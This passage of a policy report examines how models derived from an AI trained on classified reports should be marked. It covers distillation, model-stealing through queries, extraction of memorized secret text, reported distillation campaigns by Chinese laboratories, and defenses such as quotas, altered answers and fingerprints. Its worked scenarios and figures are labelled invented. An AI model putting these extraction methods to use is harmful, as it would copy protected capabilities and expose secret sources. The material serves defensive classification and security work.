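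The result depended on the student's starting weights. Lee and colleagues also took a model that could process Korean and trained it to match the outputs of one that could not, until the two behaved almost identically. The first model still relearned Korean quickly, because its weights had kept some of the ability.

Distillation can leave out memorized text and still pass on hidden traits, because the student learns only from the teacher's behavior on the training prompts. The student cannot learn a passage that the teacher never outputs and that does not affect the teacher's other outputs, but it can pick up a trait that slightly changes every output, especially if the two models started from the same weights.

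Training from random weights takes a lot of data. Lee and colleagues used 2 billion tokens to train their model of only 100 million parameters. The agency's 2 million answers would total about 1 billion tokens if they averaged 500 each, which is far too little to train an 8-billion-parameter model from random weights. The agency would have to start from an existing open model. For the reports, this serves the same purpose as starting from random weights, as long as the open model never trained on them.

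Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper method, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets the mix of model and noise, from 0 (the intact model) to 1 (only noise), and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required. Any α below 1 leaves a scaled copy of the parent's weights in the student's starting point, so the result should be treated like a merged model and stay Secret.

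### Reviewing the example's student

Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 answers that passed the review is in fact classified. This could happen if 1% of the final model's answers were classified and the staff caught 99% of those.

2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200 classified answers in the training set

The file of answers is therefore Secret, whatever the student retained. Distillation offers little protection because the student trained directly on the 200 answers. At the rates for ordinary fine-tuning in the table above, it would memorize between 0.17% and 0.86% of them, or 0.3 to 1.7 answers on average. If memorizing one answer doesn't affect the odds of memorizing another, the chance that it memorized at least one is between 29% and 82%. These figures are a rough guide, because the rates come from web text that the models saw four or five times, and because a student can learn a fact without memorizing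 its wording.

A spot check could not establish that the set is free of classified answers. With 200 in the set, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even a clean sample of 30,000 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 200 in the full set. If a second team reread everything and caught 90% of the remaining errors, 20 would be left, and a student trained on the corrected set would have a 3% to 16% chance of memorizing at least one. The second team may catch less than 90%, however, because two teams using the same guide tend to miss the same things.

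The reviewer should take these steps:

1. Protect the student and the answers as Secret until the review is finished.
2. Check the training records for the student's starting weights, the source of the questions, and whether engineers used text or probabilities.
3. Find out whether the final model had Secret reports in its prompts when it wrote the answers. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that even filtered, unrelated outputs can help someone who has the model's weights identify a secret in its prompt.
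4. Have a second team reread all the answers, list each classified fact they find, and search the remaining answers for the same facts in other words.
5. Have engineers remove the classified answers and train a new student from the original starting weights.
6. Have them train a control student in the same way, on the original open-weight model's answers to the same questions.
7. Test all three students on the facts, on passages from the reports, and on any classified capability or relationship.

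A student retrained without the examples its predecessor memorized can still memorize others. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 examples that a student had memorized and repeated the distillation, the new student memorized four different ones.

Suppose the second team finds 180 of the 200 classified answers, which disclose 60 different facts. Testers ask each student about every fact and try the same 1,000 report passages as before. These results are invented:

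| Version | Facts stated correctly | Classified passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control student | 2 of 60 | 0 |
| First student | 17 of 60 | 1 |
| Retrained student | 3 of 60 | 0 |

The first student is Secret. A derivative classifier can mark it Secret by citing the reports that contain the facts. Any other student trained on the uncorrected answers should also start out Secret, but the result does not change the marking of students trained on different answers.

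The retrained student did about as well as the control, so its three correct answers may be guesses. Testers should still search the training set for any fact that the student got right and the control did not, in case another classified answer remains. If they find nothing, the test, the second reading and the training records would justify treating the student as unclassified as far as its training data is concerned. The test alone would not be enough, because testers can ask only about facts they know of, and about 20 classified answers are still in the set. An official with classification authority over the reports should decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the agency can keep the student classified as Secret and use it on its classified network.

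If a guide classified the final model's ability to break the encryption on a foreign army's radios, none of these results would show that the student is unclassified, and testers would have to measure that ability directly. If the student performed at the level the guide describes, it would be Secret even if all 2 million answers were unclassified. If it fell short, testers should train a copy briefly on similar public problems and measure it again, since Lee and colleagues showed that a little training can restore an ability that no longer appears in a model's outputs.

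## Limiting what leaks through queries

The agency in the invented example made its own student model, but anyone who can query the final model and keep the answers could make another without access to the 140 GB weights file. An agency that protects only the file therefore leaves this way of copying the model open.

### What a questioner can take

Someone who can only query a model may be able to copy its behavior by training another model on many of its answers, calculate some of its weights from its outputs, or get it to reproduce secret text that it memorized.

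| What the questioner takes | Answers needed | Ground for classification most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Thousands for a narrow skill, millions for a broad one | Capability |
| Weights | Thousands for very simple models. No public case covers a whole large language model | Training method |
| Secret text | As few as one | Training data |

Researchers recovered whole models early on, when the models were small. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues reproduced a model on Amazon's online service almost exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML's service with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes.

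Researchers have recovered only a small part of the billions of weights in large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in fees. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token) and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to defend against the method.

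If the final model in the example is 8,192 numbers wide and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its last layer holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Nobody could run the model with only that layer. The width could still matter if a guide classifies an unusual design, though here it is already public because the agency started from an open model. The method relied on probabilities and settings that analysts rarely need, so returning only text removes most of this risk with little effect on their work. It also prevents outsiders from training a student model on the probabilities.

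Copying behavior is harder to prevent because it takes only text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller models. A copy can be nearly as good as its teacher at one task and much worse at another. The 7-billion-parameter student, close in size to the one in the example, scored 92.8% on the MATH test against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% against 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of the student's ability must have come from the open Qwen model it started from.

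A copier can also improve the student after distillation by having it practice on problems with checkable answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that such practice alone almost always worked better than training on a teacher's answers, and that combining the two worked best. They tested the combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

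Blocking questions about a classified subject may not protect the capability either. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its own research found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. The report gives no figures for this. If the finding is right, a student model could become better at breaking codes by training on answers about general mathematics and programming.

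### The campaigns against commercial models

All the public cases of large-scale copying concern commercial models. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, "likely with Chinese government awareness", have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

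The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three actions:

1. Detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behavior, for example by comparing how much customers use with what they pay for.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that they are less useful for training.
3. Share intelligence with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since one campaign may use several of them.

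The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates but not for the original R1.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second Anthropic report, from September, covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them.

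| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

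The September figures cover different periods, and not every exchange became training data. Zhipu, for instance, used most of the exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but it competes with them, and outsiders cannot check its account records. According to Lawfare, Google has reported a smaller case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

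The three laboratories accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

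After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Observers also disagree about how much the copying helped. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that copying cuts the computing a laboratory needs by several times, but not by the factor of ten that would let the laboratory catch up with the leading American companies. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated that the February exchanges with Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert concluded in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that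 this much text could meaningfully improve a model but was not a crucial factor. Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today* that distillation contributes less as laboratories do more reinforcement learning, and that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

Other commentators agree that distillation's role is limited. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow that progress but not end it. Even Kratsios wrote in an April memorandum that distilled copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

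Epoch AI's analysis and Lambert's token estimate could both be too low, because they predate Anthropic's September figures, in which Alibaba alone accounts for about nine times February's total. For a classification decision, though, a rival's overall progress matters less than whether a particular skill or fact has passed to the student model.

### What changes on a classified network

The agency has investigated the users of a classified network and they log in as themselves, so nobody can open thousands of accounts under false names. The system can also record what they ask. A person typing one question a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 17 years of working days to collect 2 million answers, while a script sending one question a second would need 23 days.

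The script might not stand out, because analysts may run software agents that send hundreds of requests for a single task, and the engineers in the example had good reason to collect 2 million answers. The log should therefore record who approved each bulk job and where the answers went, so that security staff can look for large collections that nobody approved.

A cleared user can still steal classified information. Chelsea Manning, a cleared Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks in 2010. A user can also memorize a short secret, such as the name of a covert source, and leak it without copying a file.

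Someone who steals a complete log of questions and answers can train a student model on it without querying the original model. The agency should protect the log at the level of the most sensitive answer in it, restrict who can export it, and delete old entries when its records rules allow.

### How little data a copy needs

At 500 tokens each, the 2 million answers in the example total about 1 billion tokens. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes:

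1 billion × 4 bytes = 4 gigabytes

This is one thirty-fifth the size of the final model's weights. Ordinary compression would probably shrink the text by more than half, while weights compress much less.

Limiting outgoing data is a sensible defense against theft of the weights, because a file that large takes a long time to send over a slow connection. The table shows how long each item would take to leave a network with a limit of 1 GB a day. It uses the 84-megabyte adapter calculated earlier and 5,000 reports of 12 kilobytes each.

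| Item | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 140 GB | 140 days |
| 4-bit copy | 35 GB | 35 days |
| Student's weights | 16 GB | 16 days |
| 2 million answers | 4 GB | 4 days |
| Adapter | 84 MB | 2 hours |
| All 5,000 Secret reports | 60 MB | 1.4 hours |
| One Secret report | 12 KB | 1 second |

A thief would do better to take the answers and train the student model elsewhere, because the finished model is four times larger than the answers.

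The agency would have to lower the limit to about 29 megabytes a day to make the answers as slow to remove as the weights. Suppose 500 analysts at another site use the model over the same connection and each receive 50 answers a day. Their 25,000 answers come to 50 megabytes, so the lower limit would block ordinary work. At that rate, the analysts legitimately receive 2 million answers every 80 working days.

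A limit on outgoing data therefore protects the weights well, but it protects the model's behavior poorly and hardly protects the text of a report at all. It works best if the model's server can send answers only to approved workstations, and a separate, much tighter control restricts what those workstations can send to other networks.

### What each control costs legitimate users

**Need-to-know access.** Under section 4.1(a) of the White House's order, a user needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. The need-to-know requirement is difficult to apply to a model that might reproduce any of 5,000 reports. On a strict reading, each user would need to know what is in all of them, and very few people would qualify. Training separate adapters for each subject, or using retrieval instead of training, would avoid this problem and limit how much text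 or model behavior one dishonest user could copy. However, an analyst may miss a connection between two subjects because the model cannot draw on both.

**Query quotas.** With a quota of 50 questions a day, one person would need 160 years of working days to collect 2 million answers. Quotas also slow down users who try to extract a passage by asking repeatedly. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing the passage on each attempt, the threshold Cooper and colleagues used, a user would need about 1,000 attempts on average, or 20 working days. Quotas don't protect passages that the model completes reliably, because a user can extract one with a single question.

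Query quotas hinder people with bulk work. An analyst who needs summaries of 3,000 intercepted messages would reach the limit on the first morning. Raising everyone's quota for such jobs would make the limit considerably less effective. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 900 per account, which a busy software agent might also send. A better arrangement is a low default quota with approved exceptions for named jobs.

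**Output review.** Reviewing each of the 25,000 daily answers for one minute would take 52 full-time reviewers, and every analyst would have to wait. It is more practical to review only the answers that leave the classified network. If those are 2% of the total, one person could review them in just over a working day. This can catch a source's name, but not a capability spread over thousands of harmless answers. To detect that, staff have to look for patterns in the log, such as many similar questions aimed at one skill, which is also how Anthropic distinguishes distillation from normal use.

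**Altered answers.** The agencies want companies to alter answers without telling the user (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). Javaheri and colleagues tested one method, which changes a teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. They used three settings, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At 10% and 30%, the students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they had almost caught up with students trained on unaltered answers. At 86%, some of the damage to the students lasted, mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

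The result covers only one method, tested on very small models. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that whether a defense is judged to work can depend on what researchers assume the attacker will do. For example, according to *The Distillation Game* (2026), a copier can concentrate on the answers that teach the most. That paper also found that student models gained some ability from commercial models that showed only summaries of their reasoning. Analysts need to see the reasoning to check an answer, so hiding it makes their work harder.

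Secretly altering answers is a particularly poor choice for a classified network. If the changes cut accuracy by 10%, a model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly would get only 72 right, and an analyst wrongly suspected of copying the model might act on one of the new mistakes. Secret changes are more attractive to companies because they often don't know who their customers are, but an agency that suspects one of its own users can suspend the account and ask the person what the answers were for.

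### Testing whether an unknown model descends from the parent

If a suspicious model appears outside the agency, testers can compare its weights or outputs with those of the final model, or look for a signal planted in advance.

Comparing weights requires a copy of the suspect model's weights. It works well for a stolen copy, a quantized version or a light fine-tune, because most of the weights remain close to the parent's. It cannot link a distilled student to its teacher, because the student has its own weights, though it may show which open model the student started from. Extensive retraining can also hide a connection, as with the specialist models mentioned earlier.

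Comparing outputs requires only query access to the suspect model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the parent consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. Two models that share many unusual mistakes are probably related. In one example, a related model gave the same answer as the parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

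As with membership tests, even a 1% error rate is a problem when few candidates are descendants. If 5 of 1,000 models descend from the final model, testers would find about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be descendants. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. Their 770 pairs covered changes to a model's weights, so the 87.8% figure may not apply to a distilled student model.

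The final model in the example started from a public open-weight model. Anyone can build on that original, and the resulting models will share many of its mistakes. Testers should therefore choose questions that the final model and the original answer differently, and run the same test on several models that other people have built from the original.

The agency can get around this with its training log. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order of the training data. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a model's behavior should correlate slightly with the order of its training examples. Only the final model and its descendants should show a correlation with the order used in the agency's 20,000 steps. The test provably controls false positives and can work from text alone. The correlation would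 probably be much weaker in a student, because it learned from the answers and not from the documents.

Planted signals are better suited to students, but the agency has to add them before the answers leak. In one common scheme, a secret key marks some of the possible next tokens as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favors them. A student trained on the answers picks up a weaker form of the same preference. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious formula for testing it:

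p = e^(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of places tested, γ is the share of tokens marked green, and g is the average probability that the suspect model gives to green tokens. p is an upper limit on the chance that an unrelated model would have a g at least that high. If γ is 50% and g is 52%, testing 1,000 places gives a p of 0.45, which is too high to be useful as evidence. Testing 10,000 places gives 0.0003.

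Xu and colleagues improved the scheme by favoring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. On a set of mathematics problems, p fell from 0.09 with the older method to 0.01 with the new one, and the teacher was equally accurate under both. The signal still changes some answers slightly, so the agency should measure the effect on its analysts' work before turning the signal on. It should also check that the signal survives reinforcement learning, given what Javaheri and colleagues found about altered answers.

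A model calling itself Claude is weaker evidence of distillation than any of these tests. Lambert attributes this behavior in Chinese models to training on Claude's outputs, but people post Claude's answers all over the web, so a model could learn it from those posts even if its developers never queried Claude.

Proof of descent also does not show that the suspect model contains anything classified. A student model trained on 2 million answers about gardening can carry a signal planted in those answers. Testers still have to check whether the model can output a secret fact or perform at the level described in a classification guide.

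### After a student leaks

Suppose an employee takes the 2 million answers abroad, and a foreign laboratory trains a student model on them and publishes the student's weights. Under section 1.1(c) of the White House order, the unauthorized disclosure of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify anything. The final model therefore stays Secret, and so do the roughly 200 classified answers in the file. The word "similar" matters because the student may state a secret in different words from the report.

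The government took the same position after WikiLeaks published State Department cables in 2010. The Office of Management and Budget told federal employees and contractors that the cables remained classified even though anyone could read them online. A cleared engineer should therefore not download the leaked student model to an unclassified laptop to test it. The agency should test it on a classified system and should not publicly confirm which of its answers are true.

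The marking does not bind the foreign laboratory. The United States can prosecute the employee and may be able to sanction the laboratory, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to do over commercial models in July, but neither step deletes the student model. Once other people have downloaded its weights, even the laboratory cannot recall them.

The agency then has to assume that adversaries have whatever the student can reveal. If that includes a source's name, protecting the source is more urgent than deciding how to mark the file. If the student can break a foreign army's encryption, the army may test it and change its radios. The official who classified the capability should then reconsider whether secrecy still prevents any damage, and may declassify the capability. Until that happens, the agency's own student stays Secret if it has the same capability, even while people abroad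 use the leaked one.

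## Writing the inheritance rule into a classification guide

The reviewer in the invented example marked each file by working through its history, which required logs, tests and weeks of reading. An equally careful reviewer in another office could still mark the same adapter Secret, because the rules allow either presumption. An original classification authority can settle this by adding entries for descendants to a classification guide. Derivative classifiers could then look up the marking for most files instead of arguing about what "generating in new form" means.

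### What an entry must contain

The Department of Defense's manual sets out the format of a guide, a table in which each row describes one element of information. The columns give its classification level, the reason under section 1.4 of the executive order, the declassification date, any limits on distribution, any category of controlled unclassified information, and remarks. The official adds three short statements under each classified row: why the information deserves protection ("Value"), what harm disclosure would cause ("Damage"), and how people may discuss the subject openly ("Unclassified").

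The level column causes the most trouble for models. It may contain only Top Secret, Secret, Confidential, Unclassified or CUI (controlled unclassified information). The manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum". An official therefore cannot write "same level as the parent". If an element can have different levels in different circumstances, each level needs its own row. A general rule for checkpoints, quantized copies, adapters, merged models and student models at three classified levels would take 15 rows, plus rows for the unclassified cases, because the tables must also show what is not classified.

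A guide needs fewer rows if it describes what files contain instead of listing every kind of file. "Weights trained on Secret reports, and any model computed from those weights" covers checkpoints, quantized copies and merged models in one line. But an element as broad as "Any model derived from classified information" would not help someone decide how to classify a distilled student model. The manual warns that classifiers who lack detail will make their own interpretations, some of them wrong.

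If several organizations share a program, a senior official can issue a core guide of common entries, and each organization adds its own annex. This would suit models well, because the core guide could hold the entry for quantized copies while an annex recorded the step at which Secret reports entered a particular training run. The official also has to coordinate with offices whose guides cover similar information. Otherwise, two offices could hold the same weights under different markings.

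Any change to what is classified, or at what level, needs the official's signature. The manual requires a review every five years, or sooner if circumstances change significantly. For models, an annual review would be safer because new extraction methods have quickly overturned older test results.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that every model derived from a classified model inherits its classification. The closest public precedent is a now-defunct export control on the weights of the most advanced models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2025 as ECCN 4E091. A note in BIS (2025) kept a covered foreign model under the control after "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques".

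Under a narrower rule, a file inherits a classification only if it was exposed to classified data. *Securing Sensitive AI* (Amaya and McDonald, 2025), the source of the contractor's claim in the first section, argues that models trained on sensitive data take its classification because adversaries can extract the data from them. That reasoning covers models that hold the data but may not cover every student model, and the article lists distillation among the ways to reduce exposure.

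A capability rule would classify a descendant only if it performs well enough. BIS took this approach when it decided which models to control in the first place. It called training compute, the number of operations used in training, "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needed an export license, unless they were less capable than the best published model.

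Under the last rule, someone reviews each file individually. Amaya and McDonald would keep the model locked down by default and allow this review only as an exception in rare, mission-critical cases. The agency would have to define exactly what is sensitive, show that the model no longer reveals it, have testers attack the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The Commerce Department has also controlled individual models. Its June 2026 directive covered Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A list of names is precise when an official signs it, but someone then has to decide whether it covers a fine-tuned version with a new name.

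These precedents carry limited weight. BIS was regulating exports, and Amaya and McDonald work for a company that sells reviews of sensitive models.

The next table applies each rule to the example, treating the Secret reports as the only reason to classify a file. The exposure rule covers any file that was trained on classified text or contains weights that were trained on it. The capability rule covers any file that achieves at least 90% of the final model's score on a set of general tests. Suppose the checkpoints reach 90% at step 4,000, the 4-bit copy and the merged model also reach it, and both students score about 70%.

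| File | Every descendant | Exposed files only | Capable files only | Individual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at steps 1,000 to 3,000 | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Checkpoints at steps 4,000 to 12,000 | Unclassified | Unclassified | Secret | Unclassified |
| Checkpoints at steps 13,000 to 19,000 | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Final model | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
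| 4-bit copy | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Adapter, stored alone | Secret | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Merged model | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| First student | Secret | Secret, once the second team finds the classified answers | Unclassified | Secret |
| Retrained student | Secret | Unclassified on the record | Unclassified | Unclassified, if an official accepts the remaining risk |

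The every-descendant rule overprotects the adapter and the retrained student. It also has no stopping point, since a student of the retrained student would inherit the classification too, as would every later student in the chain. Its advantage is that a classifier needs little evidence to apply it, only the lineage record.

If the guide names the final model as the only parent, the inheritance rule will not cover the checkpoints at steps 13,000 to 19,000, because they came before that model and do not descend from it. The table avoids this gap by treating the checkpoint at step 13,000 as the first classified parent. The guide should also say "model" rather than "file", because a rule about files would cover even a memo about parking that the final model drafted.

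The exposure rule comes closer to the right answers but needs a complete inventory of the training data and a log of when each document was added. It underprotects when the inventory is wrong. For example, the first student's records listed 2 million answers as unclassified until the second team finished reading. Loose wording is also a risk, since a rule covering models "trained on classified data" would miss the 4-bit copy, which engineers made by rounding rather than training.

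The capability rule overclassifies some models and underclassifies others. It marks nine checkpoints Secret that had never been trained on a report, and it clears the first student, which could output 17 secret facts. If the original open-weight model also scored above 90%, the rule would cover a file that anyone can download. A threshold makes sense only when an official has classified a specific capability, and the test should then measure only that capability. Because the rule relies on a test score, testers have to repeat the test after every significant change to the model.

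Individual review gives the best answer in every row, but it requires the logs, the tests and reviewers' time. Suppose an agency completes ten training runs a year, each producing 25 files, and each file takes three working days to review. That is 750 days of work a year, enough to occupy more than three full-time reviewers. Staff would have to protect each file as Secret until it was reviewed, so slow reviews would have much the same effect as the every-descendant rule.

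A sensible guide would use the exposure rule as the default for anything that contains trained weights, give each classified capability its own entry, and reserve individual review for files whose release would be useful enough to justify the work. It would also need a separate entry for compilation. If an official classifies the submarine's nine-day interval, neither of the first two rules would cover the checkpoints at steps 8,000 and 12,000.

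### When a changed model counts as new

Some drafters may want a cutoff beyond which a heavily modified model no longer counts as a version of its parent. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model should count as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The figure is indicative, and drafters should check the current guidelines before citing it.

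BIS treated further training of published models differently from further training of controlled ones. Developers could train a published model further without bringing it under the control if the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a benchmark tied to the best published model, whichever was higher. A separate provision let approved data centers outside a list of close partner countries fine-tune a controlled model without further permission, up to 25% of its original training operations, but did not release the resulting model from the control.

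Neither cutoff would work for classified training data. A common estimate of the compute needed for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the publisher trained the 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 5,000 Secret reports come to 60 megabytes, or roughly 15 million tokens, so one pass through them takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the original training. Engineers would have to make more than 330,000 passes to reach the Commission's threshold. All 20,000 steps, at 2 million tokens each, would use only about 0.3% as much computation as the original training. By this measure, the final model still counts as the public model, even though it can recite Secret reports.

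Conversely, an agency could train the final model on unclassified text until the extra compute passed one third, and the model might still retain a report. Compute measures how much work went into a change, but it is a poor indicator of whether the model still retains a particular document.

The cutoffs are more useful as a trigger for retesting. A guide could require a new capability test whenever further training of an unclassified model uses more than a set share of the model's original training compute. The share would need to be far lower than a third for a narrow capability, because a small amount of well-chosen data can teach one.

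BIS also counted all later training toward the 10²⁶ limit, so a developer could not stay under it by splitting the work into stages. It named quantization explicitly, which removes the argument that rounding the weights makes a new model. But it did not name distillation, and a lawyer could argue about whether "other techniques" includes training a separate student model. A classification guide should therefore name student models explicitly.

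The exemption for models weaker than the best published one is also worth borrowing. As public models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without anyone rewriting the control. The Defense Department's manual similarly lets an official tie declassification to an independently verifiable event, with a date no more than 25 years away as a backstop. An entry for a code-breaking capability could end when a published model matches it, but the match could be hard to verify because the test for it may itself be classified.

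### Sample entries

The example entries below are invented. They cover one training run and omit the columns for distribution limits and controlled unclassified information. In this example, no report used through step 15,000 has a declassification date later than June 30, 2049, and a report marked 50X1-HUM entered training at step 15,500.

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | Remarks |
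|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at steps 1,000 to 12,000 | U | | | Confirm the hash against the training log. Check the compilation and capability entries before release. |
| Checkpoints at steps 13,000 to 15,000 | S | 1.4(c) | June 30, 2049 | Includes optimizer state and saved gradients. |
| Checkpoints at steps 16,000 to 20,000, including the final model | S | 1.4(c) | 50X1-HUM | Includes optimizer state and saved gradients. |
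| Quantized copy of the final model, at any number of bits | S | 1.4(c) | 50X1-HUM | A failed extraction test does not lower the level. |
| Adapter trained on the Secret reports or on the final model's answers | S | 1.4(c) | 50X1-HUM | Applies even when stored without a base model. |
| Adapter trained on the final model with unclassified text only, stored alone | U | | | Treat as Secret when loaded with the final model or merged into it. Check the mission entry. |
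| Student trained on the final model's token probabilities, or on answers without an approved review | S | 1.4(c) | 50X1-HUM | Includes the file of answers or probabilities. |
| Student trained only on the text of reviewed answers and approved by hash | U | | | The program's original classification authority approves each student in writing. Later versions need new approval. |

Section 1.4(c) of the executive order covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology. Under the manual, an official may apply the 50X1-HUM marking at the time of original classification only if the interagency appeals panel has received notice, the official is responsible for the program or supervises it, and the information appears in a guide.

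The two entries for student models show how to avoid a range of classification levels. An entry that read "Secret unless the review finds nothing" would leave the classifier to judge the review. Checking for an approved hash gives the classifier a definite answer, and it also prevents someone from applying the approval to a student that engineers have since trained further.

For the quantized copy, the three explanatory statements might read:

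- **Value:** Protects the intelligence reports that the copy can reproduce, and the people who supplied them.
- **Damage:** An adversary who extracted a report could identify its source and end the reporting.
- **Unclassified:** Staff may say that the agency compresses language models to run on cheaper hardware. They may not say what this model was trained on.

An interim memorandum would have to present these entries in the same table format.

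### Challenging a marking

The manual requires every guide to explain how to challenge a classification. Under section 1.8 of the executive order, authorized holders who believe in good faith that a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution, have an impartial official or panel review the challenge, and tell them about their right to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel.

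Under part 2001 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a holder must make a formal challenge in writing, but need only ask why information is or is not classified, or why it is classified at a certain level. The agency has 60 days to answer. If it cannot answer in that time, it must acknowledge the challenge and give a date by which it will. After 120 days without an answer, the holder can have the challenge forwarded to the panel.

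An engineer who finds the checkpoint at step 4,000 marked Secret could start the challenge process just by asking, "Why is this file Secret?" A more useful challenge would give the file's hash, attach the log showing that the first report entered training after step 12,000, and ask whether the office had some other basis for the marking.

That challenge is about how someone applied the guide. An engineer could instead challenge the entry itself, for example by arguing that the guide should not classify every quantized copy. Only an original classification authority can resolve such a challenge. Test results would help the engineer less than the training log did in the first case, because a failed extraction proves little.

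A holder can also argue that a marking is too low. If a tester gets a Secret fact out of the retrained student model after an official has approved the model, the tester should protect it and report the problem at once, because 60 days is too long to leave a Secret model on an unclassified network.

### The Pentagon's automated classification pilot

The Defense Department may soon use software to apply entries like these. A memorandum of October 5, 2026, covered by DefenseScoop, ordered the department to begin a small-scale pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), the Air Force system described in the first section, within six months. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the pilot. According to the memorandum, current procedures cause incorrect classifications that keep data in separate systems and slow its release to the public. The department also has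 a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

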